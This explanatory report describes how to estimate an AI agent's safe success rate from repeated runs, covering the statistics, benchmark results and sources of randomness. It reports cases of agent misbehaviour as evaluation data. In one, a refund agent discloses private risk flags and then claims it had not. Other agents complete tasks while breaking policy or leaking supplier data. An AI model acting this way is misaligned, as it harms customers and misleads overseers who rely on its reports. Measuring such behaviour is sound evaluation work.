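# Estimating how often an AI agent succeeds safely, from repeated runs

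## Runs, verdicts and the quantity being estimated

An AI agent is a language model set up to carry out tasks by taking actions. It can search a database, send an email or run code, then use the result to choose its next action. An agent given the same task twice will often take different routes. One attempt may reach the goal and the other fail, or both may reach it while one breaks a safety rule. The safe success rate is the probability that a single attempt reaches the goal without breaking any safety rule. Evaluators can't determine this probability from the agent's code, so they estimate it by running the agent on the same tasks several times and counting the attempts that meet both conditions.

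### What a run contains

An agent consists of a model that produces text and a program, which developers call a scaffold or harness, that passes the model's requests to outside tools and feeds the results back. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) define an agent as this pair in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*. The scaffold affects the score. In *AgentBoundary*, Yang, Mi and colleagues (2026) ran GPT-5.5 in two scaffolds, and it completed 28.1% of a set of risky-looking but authorised tasks in one and 36.6% in the other. A safe success rate therefore describes a model and a scaffold together.

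A run, or trajectory, is one complete attempt by an agent at one task. Its record starts with the instructions and the user's request, then alternates between what the model wrote (reasoning, messages, tool calls) and what the environment returned. The run also includes its effects, such as money moved or files changed. Evaluators need both the record and the effects, because an agent's own account of its work can be wrong. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* gives the simple example of an agent that ends by announcing a flight booking, where the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database. In a worse case, from a joint test by the Singapore and Korea AI Safety Institutes, a refund agent noted that it must keep a customer's internal risk flags private, listed them in a message to the customer, and then reported that it had not revealed them (Baek, Noh and colleagues,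 2026, *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents in Realistic Scenarios*).

Runs differ because chance enters at many points. A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, and it normally draws each token from a probability distribution. A setting called temperature controls how far the draws stray from the most likely token. Runs can differ even at temperature 0, where the model should always take the most likely token, partly because of rounding in the arithmetic and the way servers process requests in batches. Bjarnason and colleagues ran the model Qwen3-32B ten times at temperature 0 on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software problems. With one of their scaffolds, the share it solved ranged from 19.8% to 25.2%. Two runs often diverge within the first few percent of their tokens, and since every later step builds on the earlier ones, a small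 difference can grow into a different strategy.

Those figures are averages over 500 tasks, and scores on a single task can vary much more between runs. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a test of agents on office software, the model Qwen scored 0.80 in one run of an expense-reimbursement task and 0.10 in another. *AeroCopilotBench* (Yuan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gave models the copilot's job in simulated aircraft emergencies, with three runs per task. GPT-5.6-sol left out 25 procedure steps across its failed runs, but in 88% of these cases it carried out the step in at least one of the other two runs of that task. The model could therefore usually produce the step, and a single run would have been misleading whether it included the step or omitted it.

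### Two verdicts and their product

A grader, which may be a program, a model or a person, examines each run and returns two verdicts:

- The success indicator S is 1 if the run achieved the task's goal, and 0 otherwise.
- The safety indicator G is 1 if the run broke none of the stated safety rules at any step, and 0 otherwise. A breach of a stated rule is a violation.

Yuan and colleagues score each safety rule 1 if the whole run complies with it and 0 if not. Their safety verdict is the product of these scores, so one breach at any step makes it 0. One of their rules, from the aircraft's handbook, forbids opening the cabin vents before an electrical fire is out. An agent that opens them too early breaks the rule even if it closes them again.

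G is only as good as its list of rules. Evaluators have to decide, for instance, whether an unsafe action counts if the agent proposes it but never carries it out (Yang and colleagues count it). An agent that does nothing will usually get G = 1, since most rules forbid actions.

The quantity of interest for one run is the product

$$Y = S \cdot G,$$

which equals 1 when the run both succeeded and stayed safe, and 0 in the three other cases. Taking the product inside each run preserves the information about whether success and safety occurred together.

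The same quantity goes by several names. Yuan and colleagues call its average the safety-gated success rate, and Baek and colleagues report it as the share of runs that were fully correct and fully safe. Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026), in *The Verifier Tax*, call it the "safe success rate" and compute it as the average of reward × (1 − violation), which is S × G in the present notation. They had to add the second factor because their tasks came from τ-bench, a benchmark of simulated airline and retail customer service, where the reward depends on the final state of the database and on whether the agent gave the user the required information. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, point out that an agent can earn the full reward (S = 1) after returning an item without the customer's explicit confirmation, which the shop's policy forbids (G = 0).

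How we treat attempts that run out of steps can noticeably change the estimated success rate. Baek and colleagues left them out. In one set of 60 attempts, a model hit the limit 8 times and was fully correct and safe 10 times, which gives 10/52, or 19.2%. Counting the unfinished attempts as failures would give 10/60, or 16.7%. Counting them seems better for judging a release, because a customer whose request stalls has not had it met. Here, an attempt that hits its limit short of the goal therefore counts as a run with S = 0.

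### Ten runs of a refund agent

Suppose a shop wants to let an agent handle refunds. The test task is a customer with a faulty headset who is entitled to her money back. S is 1 if the refund went through and the ticket is closed. G is 1 if the agent verified the customer's identity before paying, kept within the refund limit, and disclosed nothing from the shop's internal notes. (The goal and the first two rules resemble a sample grader from Anthropic, and the third comes from the kind of leak that Baek and colleagues saw.) The shop runs the agent ten times on this one task:

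| | Safe (G = 1) | Unsafe (G = 0) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Succeeded (S = 1) | 6 | 2 | 8 |
| Failed (S = 0) | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Total | 7 | 3 | 10 |

The agent succeeded in 8 of 10 runs, stayed safe in 7, and did both in 6. Its observed success is 0.8, its observed safety 0.7 and its observed safe success 0.6. The success figure includes two runs in which the customer got a refund but the agent broke a rule, which a report giving only that figure would not show.

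One model that Baek and colleagues tested on six scenarios, with ten runs each, was fully correct in 23 of 60 runs and fully safe in 31, but both in only 10. More than half of its fully correct runs, 13 of 23, were therefore not fully safe.

### Expectation, bias and standard error

The shop wants to know what the agent will tend to do, not just what it did in those ten runs. This requires some vocabulary from statistics, which is easiest to explain with a coin.

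Write 1 for heads and 0 for tails. The *expectation* of a toss is the value that the average settles towards as the tosses go on without end. For a fair coin it is 0.5, though no single toss ever shows 0.5. When a quantity can only be 0 or 1, its expectation is the same number as the probability of a 1. Y is such a quantity, so for the refund task the shop is after

$$q_i = \mathbb{E}[Y \mid \text{task } i],$$

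the expected value of Y when the agent attempts task i. This per-task rate is a fixed property of the agent and the task, in the way that a coin has a fixed chance of heads whether or not anyone tosses it.

An *estimator* is a method for turning data into a guess at an unknown number. "Toss ten times and divide the number of heads by ten" is an estimator, and the 0.6 it might produce is an estimate. The shop used the same method, so its 0.6 is an estimate of q_i, not q_i itself.

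An estimator has *bias* if its average over many repetitions differs from the true value. The fraction of tosses that land heads is an unbiased estimate of a coin's probability of heads. But if someone tosses a fair coin ten times, then ten more, and reports only the session with more heads, the reported fraction will average about 0.59. A developer who runs an evaluation twice and publishes the higher score introduces the same kind of bias. Recording errors can also cause bias. If the person recording the tosses writes down one tail in ten as a head, the estimate for a fair coin will average 0.55, and it will get closer to 0.55 as the number of tosses grows.

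The *standard error* is the typical distance between an estimate and the true value that comes from sampling alone. For a coin with probability p of heads and n tosses it is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives this formula for tests scored 0 or 1, using the observed average in place of the unknown p. The standard error for a fair coin is about 0.16 with ten tosses and about 0.016 with a thousand, so ten times the precision takes a hundred times as many tosses. A fair coin shows six or more heads in ten tosses about 38% of the time, so the shop's six safe successes are quite compatible with an agent that handles this task safely and successfully only half the time.

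### From one task to many

Most evaluations use more than one task, and the per-task rates can differ widely. Averaged over 12 models, the success rates of the 73 tasks in Yuan and colleagues' benchmark ran from 0 to 0.972. For M tasks, the safe success rate is the average

$$q = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} q_i,$$

in which each task has the same weight.

Writers in this field use k for two different things. Some use it for the number of runs they made. Miller writes K for the number of times a model answers each question, and *Exploring the System 1 Thinking Capability of Large Reasoning Models* (2025) reports a pass@1 score averaged over k = 5 answers. Elsewhere, k is the number of attempts a metric refers to, as in pass@k (the chance that at least one of k attempts passes) and pass^k (the chance that all k do). To distinguish the two, Bjarnason and colleagues write m for the number of runs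 made, and Yao and colleagues write n. This report uses n for the number of runs made on each task and k for the number of attempts in pass@k or pass^k. For example, the refund agent has n = 10, and we can use those ten runs to estimate pass@3 or pass^3.

In the formula, n is the number of independent attempts. *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) is largely a warning against using the number of test cases for a single program instead. For example, ten checks on a single refund count as one run, so n is 1.

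### Who uses the number, and for which tasks

Developers want the safe success rate when they decide whether to release an agent or a new version of one. Anthropic recommends that they keep a regression suite, a set of tasks the agent already handles, so that a falling score signals that something has broken. Benchmark authors use the rate to compare models. In *AeroCopilotBench*, the best of the 12 models reached 0.726 and the weakest 0.123. Outside evaluators want it too, such as the two institutes behind the refund test. According to NAAIMES's *Best Practice* (2026), a guide from an international network of governments that works on AI measurement, businesses and governments will need such evaluators to judge how best to adopt AI. The guide leaves agents mostly to other documents because agents raise further questions of method, including reliability.

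These users do not all need the same q. A developer with a regression suite may want to know how the agent does on exactly those M tasks. A shop about to open its agent to the public wants to know how the agent will do on requests it has not yet received. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, published by the US standards institute NIST, call the first quantity benchmark accuracy and the second generalized accuracy. For generalized accuracy, q is the average of q_i over the whole population of tasks. The M tasks are a sample from that population, so their average is only an estimate of q.

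The choice changes how uncertain the estimate is. If the task set is fixed, the only randomness is in the agent's behaviour, and enough runs per task will estimate q as precisely as needed. If the tasks are a sample, a different sample would have given a different average, and more runs on the same tasks cannot remove that uncertainty. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) reports 52 runs of each configuration on a single coding task, which provide good evidence about that task but very little about coding in general. NIST's *New Report*, the announcement of Keller and colleagues' work, notes that two models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

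It helps when evaluators state which kind of uncertainty they mean. *AgentS4D* (2026), a safety benchmark whose 328 cases derive from 76 source tasks, states that its intervals reflect the choice of source tasks and not the variation between repeated runs.

Treating tasks as a sample also requires an assumption that is often doubtful. Miller explicitly assumes that a test's questions were drawn at random from a large unseen population, but few evaluators choose tasks that way. Anthropic advises teams starting out to collect 20 to 50 tasks from real failures. This is sensible for finding faults, but such tasks are probably harder than ordinary work, so q on them is a poor estimate of q on ordinary work.

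Yuan and colleagues wrote their 73 tasks by varying 12 emergency scenarios, one of which has only 2 tasks while another has 12. The model GLM-5.1 beats GLM-5.2 0.530 to 0.457 when every task has equal weight, but GLM-5.2 is slightly ahead, 0.469 to 0.455, when every scenario does. Both comparisons use the same runs, so the choice of weighting depends on which mix of emergencies the person using the estimate has in mind.

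## Multiplying success and safety within each run

The refund agent succeeded in 8 of its 10 runs, stayed safe in 7, and did both in 6, so its rate of safe success was 0.6. Multiplying the overall success and safety rates instead gives 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56, which is the probability that one randomly chosen run succeeded and a second, chosen independently from the same ten, was safe. A customer gets only one run and needs it to be both successful and safe, so success and safety must be multiplied within each run before averaging across runs.

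### The covariance between success and safety

Write s for the success rate E[S], g for the safety rate E[G] and q for the safe success rate E[SG]. The gap between q and s × g is the *covariance* of S and G, which measures whether the two tend to be high in the same runs. By definition,

$$\mathrm{Cov}(S,G) = \mathbb{E}[(S-s)(G-g)].$$

Multiplying out the brackets gives E[SG] − s·E[G] − g·E[S] + sg. The last three terms add up to −sg, so the covariance equals q − sg, and therefore

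$$\mathbb{E}[SG] = \mathbb{E}[S]\,\mathbb{E}[G] + \mathrm{Cov}(S,G).$$

For the refund agent this reads 0.6 = 0.56 + 0.04.

We can also write the covariance in terms that are easier to picture. Let a be the share of successful runs that were safe, and b the share of failed runs that were safe. Then q = sa and g = sa + (1 − s)b, and a line of algebra gives

$$\mathrm{Cov}(S,G) = s(1-s)(a-b).$$

The refund agent was safe in 6 of its 8 successes and 1 of its 2 failures, so the covariance is 0.8 × 0.2 × (0.75 − 0.5) = 0.04. Its sign depends only on whether successes are safer than failures. If they are, multiplying the averages underestimates q, and if failures are safer, it overestimates q.

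Both signs occur in real data. *SafeVLA-Bench* (Fan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested models that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. It checked simulated runs against limits such as 200 newtons of contact force, or 5 millimetres of movement for an object the robot was not supposed to touch. Across 18,000 runs, 58% of failures broke a limit, compared with 22% of successes. The reported success rates imply that about 83% of these runs succeeded, which makes q about 0.65, while s × g is about 0.60. A plausible reason for the positive sign is that clumsy movements make a robot more likely both to fail the task and to knock something over.

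The data-leakage test by the Singapore and Korea AI Safety Institutes gives evidence of the opposite, a negative covariance between success and safety. Baek and colleagues gave three unnamed models 12 office and customer-service scenarios, six written by each institute. Each institute built its own version of all 12 and ran every model ten times on each. In Singapore's version of the Korean-written scenarios, Model A was fully correct in 40 of its 56 finished runs and fully safe in 26. Multiplying the rates predicts that about 19 runs would be both, but only 12 were. The same calculation gives a negative covariance for five of the six combinations of model and scenario set in Singapore's runs. In the sixth, the covariance is zero because Model B was safe in every run.

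One of the Singapore scenarios suggests how this happens. A customer asks about a delayed laptop and presses the agent for the supplier's name and prices, which it must not disclose. In Singapore's runs, Models A and C handled the order perfectly in all ten runs but also broke at least one safety criterion in all ten. Stalling early has the same effect, because an agent that stalls may never reach the step where it could leak anything, so some of its failures are safe.

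### What the separate rates leave open

Suppose a developer publishes s and g but not q. The covariance is then unknown, but q can't be just anything. A run that is both successful and safe is in particular successful, so SG ≤ S, and likewise SG ≤ G. Also, (1 − S)(1 − G) is never negative, and multiplying it out gives SG ≥ S + G − 1. Averaging these inequalities over runs gives

$$\max(0,\; s+g-1) \;\le\; q \;\le\; \min(s,g).$$

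For the refund agent, a success rate of 0.8 and a safety rate of 0.7 put q between 0.5 and 0.7. The value of q would be 0.5 if all three unsafe runs had succeeded, and 0.7 if all seven safe runs had.

Observed values can be near either bound. Of Model A's 56 runs, at least 40 + 26 − 56 = 10 and at most 26 could have been both correct and safe. The observed count was 12, close to the minimum. On one set of tabletop tasks tested by Fan and colleagues, the policy OpenVLA-7B succeeded in 69.5% of runs and was safe in 85.5%. All of its successes were safe, so q was 69.5%, the highest value the bounds allow.

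The bounds narrow as either rate approaches 1. On another set, the policy π0.5 succeeded in 99% of runs and was safe in 75.5%, so q must be between 74.5% and 75.5%. When both rates are moderate, the bounds are wide. If s and g are both 0.6, q could be anywhere from 0.2 to 0.6.

These results hold only if all three rates cover the same runs, which is not always the case in published tables. In Korea's runs of the Korean scenarios, Model C was fully safe in 19 of 50 runs but both correct and safe in 11 of 60. The denominators differ because the institutes leave safety criteria that did not apply out of the safety figures. Putting 19/50 and 11/60 into the same formula would give a meaningless covariance.

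### When the tasks differ

Suppose an agent has two tasks. It always succeeds at the first but breaks a rule every time, and it always fails the second harmlessly. Its average success and average safety are both 0.5, so their product is 0.25. But no run is both successful and safe, so q is 0.

Neither verdict varies within either task here, so the covariance within each task is zero. All of it comes from the difference between the tasks. In general, writing s_i and g_i for the success and safety rates on task i, the covariance over M equally weighted tasks splits into two parts:

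$$\mathrm{Cov}(S,G) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\mathrm{Cov}_i(S,G) + \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}(s_i-s)(g_i-g).$$

The first part is the average covariance within a task, and the second measures whether tasks with high success also have high safety. In the two-task case, the second part is −0.25, which exactly cancels the 0.25. Multiplying s_i by g_i on each task and then averaging would give the correct result in this case, but it would still omit the first part, which is the only nonzero part in the refund example.

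The negative covariances above for the Singapore runs each pool six scenarios, and some of these, like the laptop order, are easy to complete but hard to complete safely. The totals therefore don't show that an agent that gets a given task right is more likely to leak on that task. For the robots, success and safety rates rise together across policies, but Fan and colleagues attribute most of that association to some task sets being harder than others on both measures.

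Real tasks can be as extreme as the invented ones. In a simulated kitchen task of moving an object from a drawer to a counter, every successful run by every policy broke a limit, so q is 0 for all of them, whatever their success rates. Fan and colleagues note that such a task might require contact that the rule forbids, in which case the rule should be relaxed.

### Multiplying after averaging

*GroundEval* (Flynt, 2026) combines performance and compliance at a later stage. It tests agents that answer questions from company records, and what an agent may use depends on an employee's role and the date in question. Each question gets one score for the answer and another for how the agent looked for evidence. GroundEval takes a weighted average of these scores and multiplies it by (1 − v)², where v is the rate of violations among the agent's tool calls, such as opening a transcript that the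 employee's role can't access. Flynt calls this factor a gate "at the aggregate level".

He defines v for a single run, but the published totals match the average score multiplied by a penalty for the average violation rate. In the trial he reports, all the violations came from 30 of the 96 questions, those about what a given employee could have known. The agent scored 0.468 on these before the penalty and had a violation rate of 0.124. His adjusted score for them is 0.359, which equals 0.468 × (1 − 0.124)². His adjusted score for all 96 questions is 0.350, which equals the overall score of 0.369 times the penalty for the overall violation rate of 0.026. Averaging the adjusted scores of the three groups of questions, weighted by their size, gives 0.335 instead. The penalty is milder in his total because averaging over all the questions before applying it spreads it over questions that had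 no violations.

A detail in one of Flynt's worked examples fits this reading. The agent opened forbidden meeting transcripts and committed seven violations on a single question, and its adjusted score there was 0.230. The answer scored zero, so the adjusted score is the evidence score of 0.384 times its weight of 0.6, with no further deduction.

The two methods can give very different results. Suppose an agent makes ten tool calls in every run, always reaches the goal, and breaks a rule in 10% of its calls across all runs. A graded penalty keeps (1 − 0.1)² = 81% of its score. Its safe success rate depends on how the violations are spread across runs. It is 0% if every run contains one violation, and 90% if all the violations fall in a tenth of the runs.

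A graded score is useful because it separates an agent that slips once in forty calls from one that slips in every second call, even when both slip in every run. Flynt also reports the unadjusted scores and the violation rates next to the adjusted ones, so readers can see where a low score came from. But the adjusted score is not a probability, and a shop can't tell from it how many customers would get a correct and safe result.

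The survey *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) gives a more general reason not to let capability and safety trade off. It calls them "not substitutable" because high average success can conceal rare but severe failures, and an agent that refuses everything is useless. A weighted sum of s and g would give the two-task agent 0.5, whereas multiplying them within each run prevents one from compensating for the other.

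### What the joint rate has revealed

Levy, Wiesel and colleagues (2026), in *ST-WebAgentBench*, apply the product to agents that work in a web browser. Their 375 tasks use a code-hosting site, the back office of an online shop and a customer-records system. Attached to them are 3,057 policies, about eight per task: ask before deleting a record, for example, or don't invent data to fill in a form. They define

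$$\text{CuP}_t = C_t \cdot \mathbf{1}\Big[\sum_d V_t^d = 0\Big],$$

where C_t is 1 if the agent completed task t, V_t^d counts violations of type d, and the bracketed term is 1 only if the total is zero. Averaged over tasks this is Completion under Policy, which is S × G under another name. Three openly available agents completed 24.3% of the tasks on average, but only 15.0% in compliance with every policy. About 38% of the completed tasks therefore involved a violation.

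The gap also changes how agents compare. Fan and colleagues report success together with the rate of successful but unsafe runs, and subtracting the second from the first gives q, the safe success rate. On the tabletop tasks, π0.5 and InternVLA-M1 have nearly equal success rates, 96.6% and 96.4%, but their safe success rates are 75.2% and 79.6%. OpenVLA-7B has the lowest rate of unsafe successes of all 18 policies, 10.8%, largely because it succeeds less often overall. It also has the lowest safe success rate, 58.6%.

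Developers can also use the distinction between safe and unsafe success to train a policy. Fan and colleagues took 607 pairs of successful runs by π0.5, where each pair had a safe and an unsafe run from the same starting position, and trained the policy to prefer the safe one. Success labels could not have distinguished the two runs, since both had succeeded. Over three repetitions of the training, safe success rose from 85.0% to an average of 90.5%, while success regardless of safety fell from 99.5% to 98.7%.

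In the test by the two institutes, joint rates ranged from 16.7% to 58.3% in Singapore's runs and from 15.0% to 35.0% in Korea's. Each figure is for one model on one institute's six scenarios. Model B had the highest rate, 58.3%, on the Singapore-written scenarios in Singapore's environment, but its rate on the same scenarios in Korea's environment was 35.0%. Its safety was nearly the same in both, 100% and 98.3%, so nearly all the difference was in correctness. If the institutes had published only q, readers could not have told whether safety or correctness had changed.

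Baek and colleagues conclude from their results that evaluators should measure capability and safety separately. This is compatible with using the product, and they also report the joint rate. The separate rates help explain a change in q, but as the bounds show, they can't replace q.

### Safety as a product over steps and rules

G is already a product before S multiplies it. Let G_{t,j} be 1 if the agent did not break rule j at step t, and 0 if it did. For a run of T steps under J rules,

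$$G = \prod_{t=1}^{T}\prod_{j=1}^{J} G_{t,j}.$$

Fan and colleagues found that, among robot runs that exceeded a force limit, the typical run spent less than 2% of its steps above the limit. Averaging over steps would give such a run a safety score above 0.98, but the product is 0, which seems right if one hard knock can break a glass.

A product of many probabilities is small unless each one is very close to 1. If an agent had a 1% chance of a violation at every step, independently of the other steps, it would get through 50 steps safely only about 60% of the time. Adding rules has the same effect as adding steps. In Singapore's runs of its own scenarios, Model C met 80.0% of the correctness criteria and 86.9% of the applicable safety criteria, but it met all of them in only 23.3% of runs. Levy and colleagues found that Completion under Policy was 18.2% on tasks with one active policy and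 7.1% on tasks with five or more. The tasks with more policies were different tasks and may also be harder to complete, so we can't attribute the whole drop to the extra rules. Still, a safe success rate is hard to interpret without knowing how long the tasks were and how many rules applied.

Some rules can't be checked by looking at a single step alone. For example, "Close the jar before lifting it" forbids lifting only if the jar is still open, which depends on earlier steps. *ManiGuard* (Peng, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 200 simulated household tasks for a robot arm, uses a small state machine for each rule. The state machine tracks the relevant history, updates at every step, and stays in its violation state once it enters it.

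The exact wording of an ordering rule also determines whether a robot can comply by doing nothing. It can under a weaker version, which only forbids lifting the jar before closing it, but not under a stronger version, which also requires the robot to close the jar at some point. Peng and colleagues use the weaker version throughout, partly because a breach of the stronger one doesn't occur at a definite moment.

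Evaluators also have to leave out rules that contradict the task. Fan and colleagues normally limit how far a robot may tilt an object it is carrying, but they drop this rule when the task is to put a bottle in a wine rack. If they had kept it, G would be 0 in every successful run, so the safe success rate would be 0 however well the robot performed.

### The same product in control theory

Control engineers were working with this expression well before anyone applied it to language-model agents. Abate, Prandini, Lygeros and Sastry (2008), in *Probabilistic Reachability and Safety for Controlled Discrete Time Stochastic Hybrid Systems*, consider a system whose next state depends partly on chance, and ask how likely it is to stay inside a safe set A for N steps. If x_t is the state at step t, and the indicator 1_A(x_t) is 1 when that state lies in A and 0 otherwise, the probability is

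$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\prod_{t=0}^{N}\mathbf{1}_A(x_t)\Big].$$

This is the expected value of G, with a safe set in place of a list of rules. Summers and Lygeros (2010), in *Verification of Discrete Time Stochastic Hybrid Systems*, add a target set K inside A and ask how likely the system is to reach K without leaving A first. This is the stochastic *reach-avoid* problem, and its probability is

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{j=0}^{N}\Big(\prod_{t=0}^{j-1}\mathbf{1}_{A\setminus K}(x_t)\Big)\mathbf{1}_K(x_j)\Big].$$

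The term for step j is 1 only if the system first reaches K at that step and has been safe until then. At most one term can be 1, so the sum is 1 for a run that reaches the target safely and 0 for any other.

Unlike S × G, this sum ignores everything after the agent first reaches the target. If an agent pays the refund correctly and then quotes the shop's internal notes in its goodbye message, the run counts as a success here because the agent had already reached the target. Under S × G the run scores 0, because G covers the whole run. If we check the target only at the last step, the sum reduces to the indicator of K at step N times the safety indicators of all the steps, which is S × G.

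The two fields also obtain this probability differently. Control engineers usually have a model of how the system moves from state to state, so they can calculate the probability by working backwards from the last step, and can search for the controller that maximizes it. Nobody has such a model for a language-model agent dealing with a customer, so evaluators have to run the agent repeatedly and count the runs that succeed safely.

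The benchmarks' use of the product seems to come from two related areas of research. Levy and colleagues refer to work on safe reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error under constraints. Peng and colleagues take their rules from temporal logic, a notation for specifying what a program must always or never do.

### Four outcomes behind one number

A safe success rate of 0.6 doesn't show how many of the other 40% of runs broke a rule. The refund agent broke a rule in three of its other four runs. A second agent might also have six safe successes but pass the other four customers to a human colleague without breaking any rule. Both agents would have q = 0.6, but nearly any shop would prefer the second.

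The remedy is to publish all four outcomes. It takes no further runs, since the four shares follow from the three rates:

| | Safe | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Succeeded | q | s − q |
| Failed | g − q | 1 − s − g + q |

Lyu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *ForesightSafety-VLA*, do this for four robot-control models, which they tested in simulated scenes with hazards such as hot cookware and fragile objects:

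| Model | Safe success | Unsafe success | Safe failure | Unsafe failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-oft | 0.42 | 0.06 | 0.37 | 0.15 |
| RDT | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.34 | 0.26 |
| DP | 0.24 | 0.10 | 0.34 | 0.32 |
| ACT | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.31 | 0.37 |

The first column ranks the models, but the last matters more to someone standing next to the robot. Of the failures by ACT, the weaker model, 54% were unsafe, compared with 29% for OpenVLA-oft. The share of runs that ended in safe failure barely differs between the models, so most of ACT's shortfall in safe successes is due to unsafe failures.

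Severity is harder to recover, because all four outcomes are based on yes-or-no judgments. Contacts of 201 and 500 newtons both exceed a 200-newton limit, so both give G = 0. The results also depend heavily on the limit chosen. When Fan and colleagues raised it to 500 newtons, the unsafe share of successes on the kitchen tasks fell from 45.9% to 25.5%.

Fan and colleagues therefore add a severity index, which is 0 at the limit and rises to 1 at a second, more serious threshold, usually twice the limit. A force of 201 newtons scores 0.005, and 500 newtons scores 1. The index can reverse a ranking. In the kitchen tasks, the policy π0 had the fewest unsafe successes of nine policies (12.3%) but the highest average severity. The index doesn't put different harms on a common scale, as they acknowledge. For example, pushing a salt shaker 10 millimetres gets the same score of 1 as a 400-newton blow.

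Lyu and colleagues try another correction, which reduces the score for a safe success based on how long the robot was near danger and how close it came. This lowers OpenVLA-oft's score from 0.42 to 0.35. The correction accounts for near misses, but an unsafe run still scores 0 no matter how serious the breach. It seems better to leave q unchanged and report severity alongside it, since combining them in any formula requires deciding how much worse a leaked password is than a late refund.

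An agent can earn G = 1 by doing nothing, which inflates the safety rate. The product is mostly unaffected because an idle agent also has S = 0, except on tasks whose correct outcome is to decline, where inaction earns S = 1. Peng and colleagues tested three robot policies that had not been trained on the test tasks. The policies appeared to be safe in 77.7% to 83.3% of runs but succeeded in at most 1.8%. Between half and four-fifths of that apparent safety came from runs in which the robot never touched a relevant object, which Peng and colleagues call *vacuous-safe*.

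The overall violation rate is the probability that the robot engages with the task times the probability of a violation once it has engaged. Training on safe demonstrations roughly doubled how often π0.5 engaged, from 41% to 84%, and cut its violation rate when engaged from 54% to 21%, so its overall violation rate fell only from 22.3% to 17.5%. Another model, SmolVLA, also became safer once engaged, but it attempted the task so much more often that its overall rate rose from 16.8% to 37.3%. The overall rate alone doesn't show that SmolVLA became safer once engaged. Still, the training did make it more dangerous in one sense, because a released robot would also engage more often. For that reason a developer may want a separate limit on violations in addition to a minimum for q.

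Inaction does not inflate every benchmark. Fan and colleagues looked for safe failures in which the robot never made contact with anything, and found none in 70 of their 81 combinations of policy and task set. It can be harder to tell whether a software agent attempted anything risky. Baek and colleagues mark a safety criterion as not applicable when the action it concerns never took place. In Korea's runs of the Korean scenarios, this happened for 19.1% of criteria with Model C and 4.6% with Model A. Deciding whether a criterion applies can also take judgement. In one run, the agent was supposed to summarise a list of software issues without revealing the sensitive data in them, and it read only the titles. The model grading the run counted this as safe handling, but the human checking its work marked the criterion as not applicable because the agent had never opened the sensitive data.

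## Producing the runs: seeds, randomness and independence

The per-task rate q_i is an average over all the randomness in a run. To estimate it from ten runs, an evaluator needs the randomness in each run to be independent of the others and to have the same distribution as it will after release. The verdicts alone can't show whether this happened, since ten identical verdicts could come from ten independent runs or from ten copies of one run.

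### What a seed controls

Computers make most random choices with a random number generator, a program that produces a long sequence of random-looking numbers. A seed is the number that starts the sequence. The same seed always gives the same sequence, so an evaluator who records it can, in principle, repeat a run exactly. For an agent this works only in part:

| Source of randomness | Does a seed control it? |
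|---|---|
| Choice of each token | Yes, if the model's arithmetic is repeatable |
| Rounding in that arithmetic | No |
| Timing of tools and networks | No, though simulated tools can remove it |
| Starting state of the environment | Yes in a simulation, no on a live website |
| Simulated user | As for tokens, if a language model plays the user |

The first two rows interact. Suppose a model gives the word "refund" a probability of 0.6 and "replace" a probability of 0.4. The software draws a number between 0 and 1 and picks "refund" if the number is below 0.6. A seed fixes the number drawn, say 0.59999, but not the probability it is compared with. If rounding changes that probability from 0.6 to 0.59998, the same seed produces "replace".

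### Rounding and server load

Computers store numbers to a limited precision, so the order of an addition can change its result. For example, a computer may evaluate (10²⁰ + 0.1) − 10²⁰ as 0, because the 0.1 is lost in rounding, but (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) + 0.1 as 0.1. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) argues that it is mostly wrong to blame varying outputs, as is common, on a graphics processor (GPU) running many calculations in parallel and adding up the results in whatever order they finish. A server that receives exactly the same set of requests will normally return exactly the same answers.

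The main cause is that the batch size varies. A server processes several users' requests together to save time, and the number it combines depends on how busy it is. The software splits up its sums differently for different batch sizes, so the rounding in one user's answer depends on how many other people are using the server.

To measure the effect, the lab asked a Qwen model with 235 billion parameters to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0 and received 80 different texts. All 1,000 responses matched for the first 102 tokens, up to Feynman's date of birth. Then 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City". After the lab replaced the arithmetic routines with versions that add in the same order at every batch size, all 1,000 texts were identical. In a separate test with a smaller model, the new routines increased the time for 1,000 requests from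 26 seconds to 42.

An evaluator who runs the model on their own machines can get repeatable output. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a mode for this in SGLang, a program for serving language models. The hardware also has to stay the same. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* demonstrates that the number and version of the GPUs can change the output.

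With a hosted model, which runs on the provider's servers, the evaluator controls none of this. Some hosted models don't accept a seed. In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on Thinkingbox, a set of 507 simulated business tasks, and had to leave the seed out of their requests to Mistral-Large-3. Providers may also update a model or its arithmetic routines without notice, which *Belief-State Engine* (2026) lists as a limitation of its results. A logged seed can therefore identify a hosted run, but sending it again may not reproduce that run.

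Exact repetition helps a developer find out why a run went wrong, but it adds nothing to an estimate of q. The lab's 1,000 identical texts provide no more information about the model than one of them would. If a system is fully repeatable, the evaluator has to give each run a different seed, or the n runs will count as only one.

### Sixty thousand coding runs

The ten runs of Qwen3-32B described in the first section belong to a much larger experiment by Bjarnason and colleagues. They ran three models in two scaffolds at two temperature settings, ten times each on the 500 problems of SWE-bench Verified, for a total of 60,000 attempts. For each of the twelve configurations, they compared the ten scores, any of which a team might have reported after running the benchmark once. The gap between the highest and lowest scores ranged from 2.2 to 6.0 points across configurations. If a team runs two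 versions of an agent once each and sees a gain of two points, the gain could easily be due to chance.

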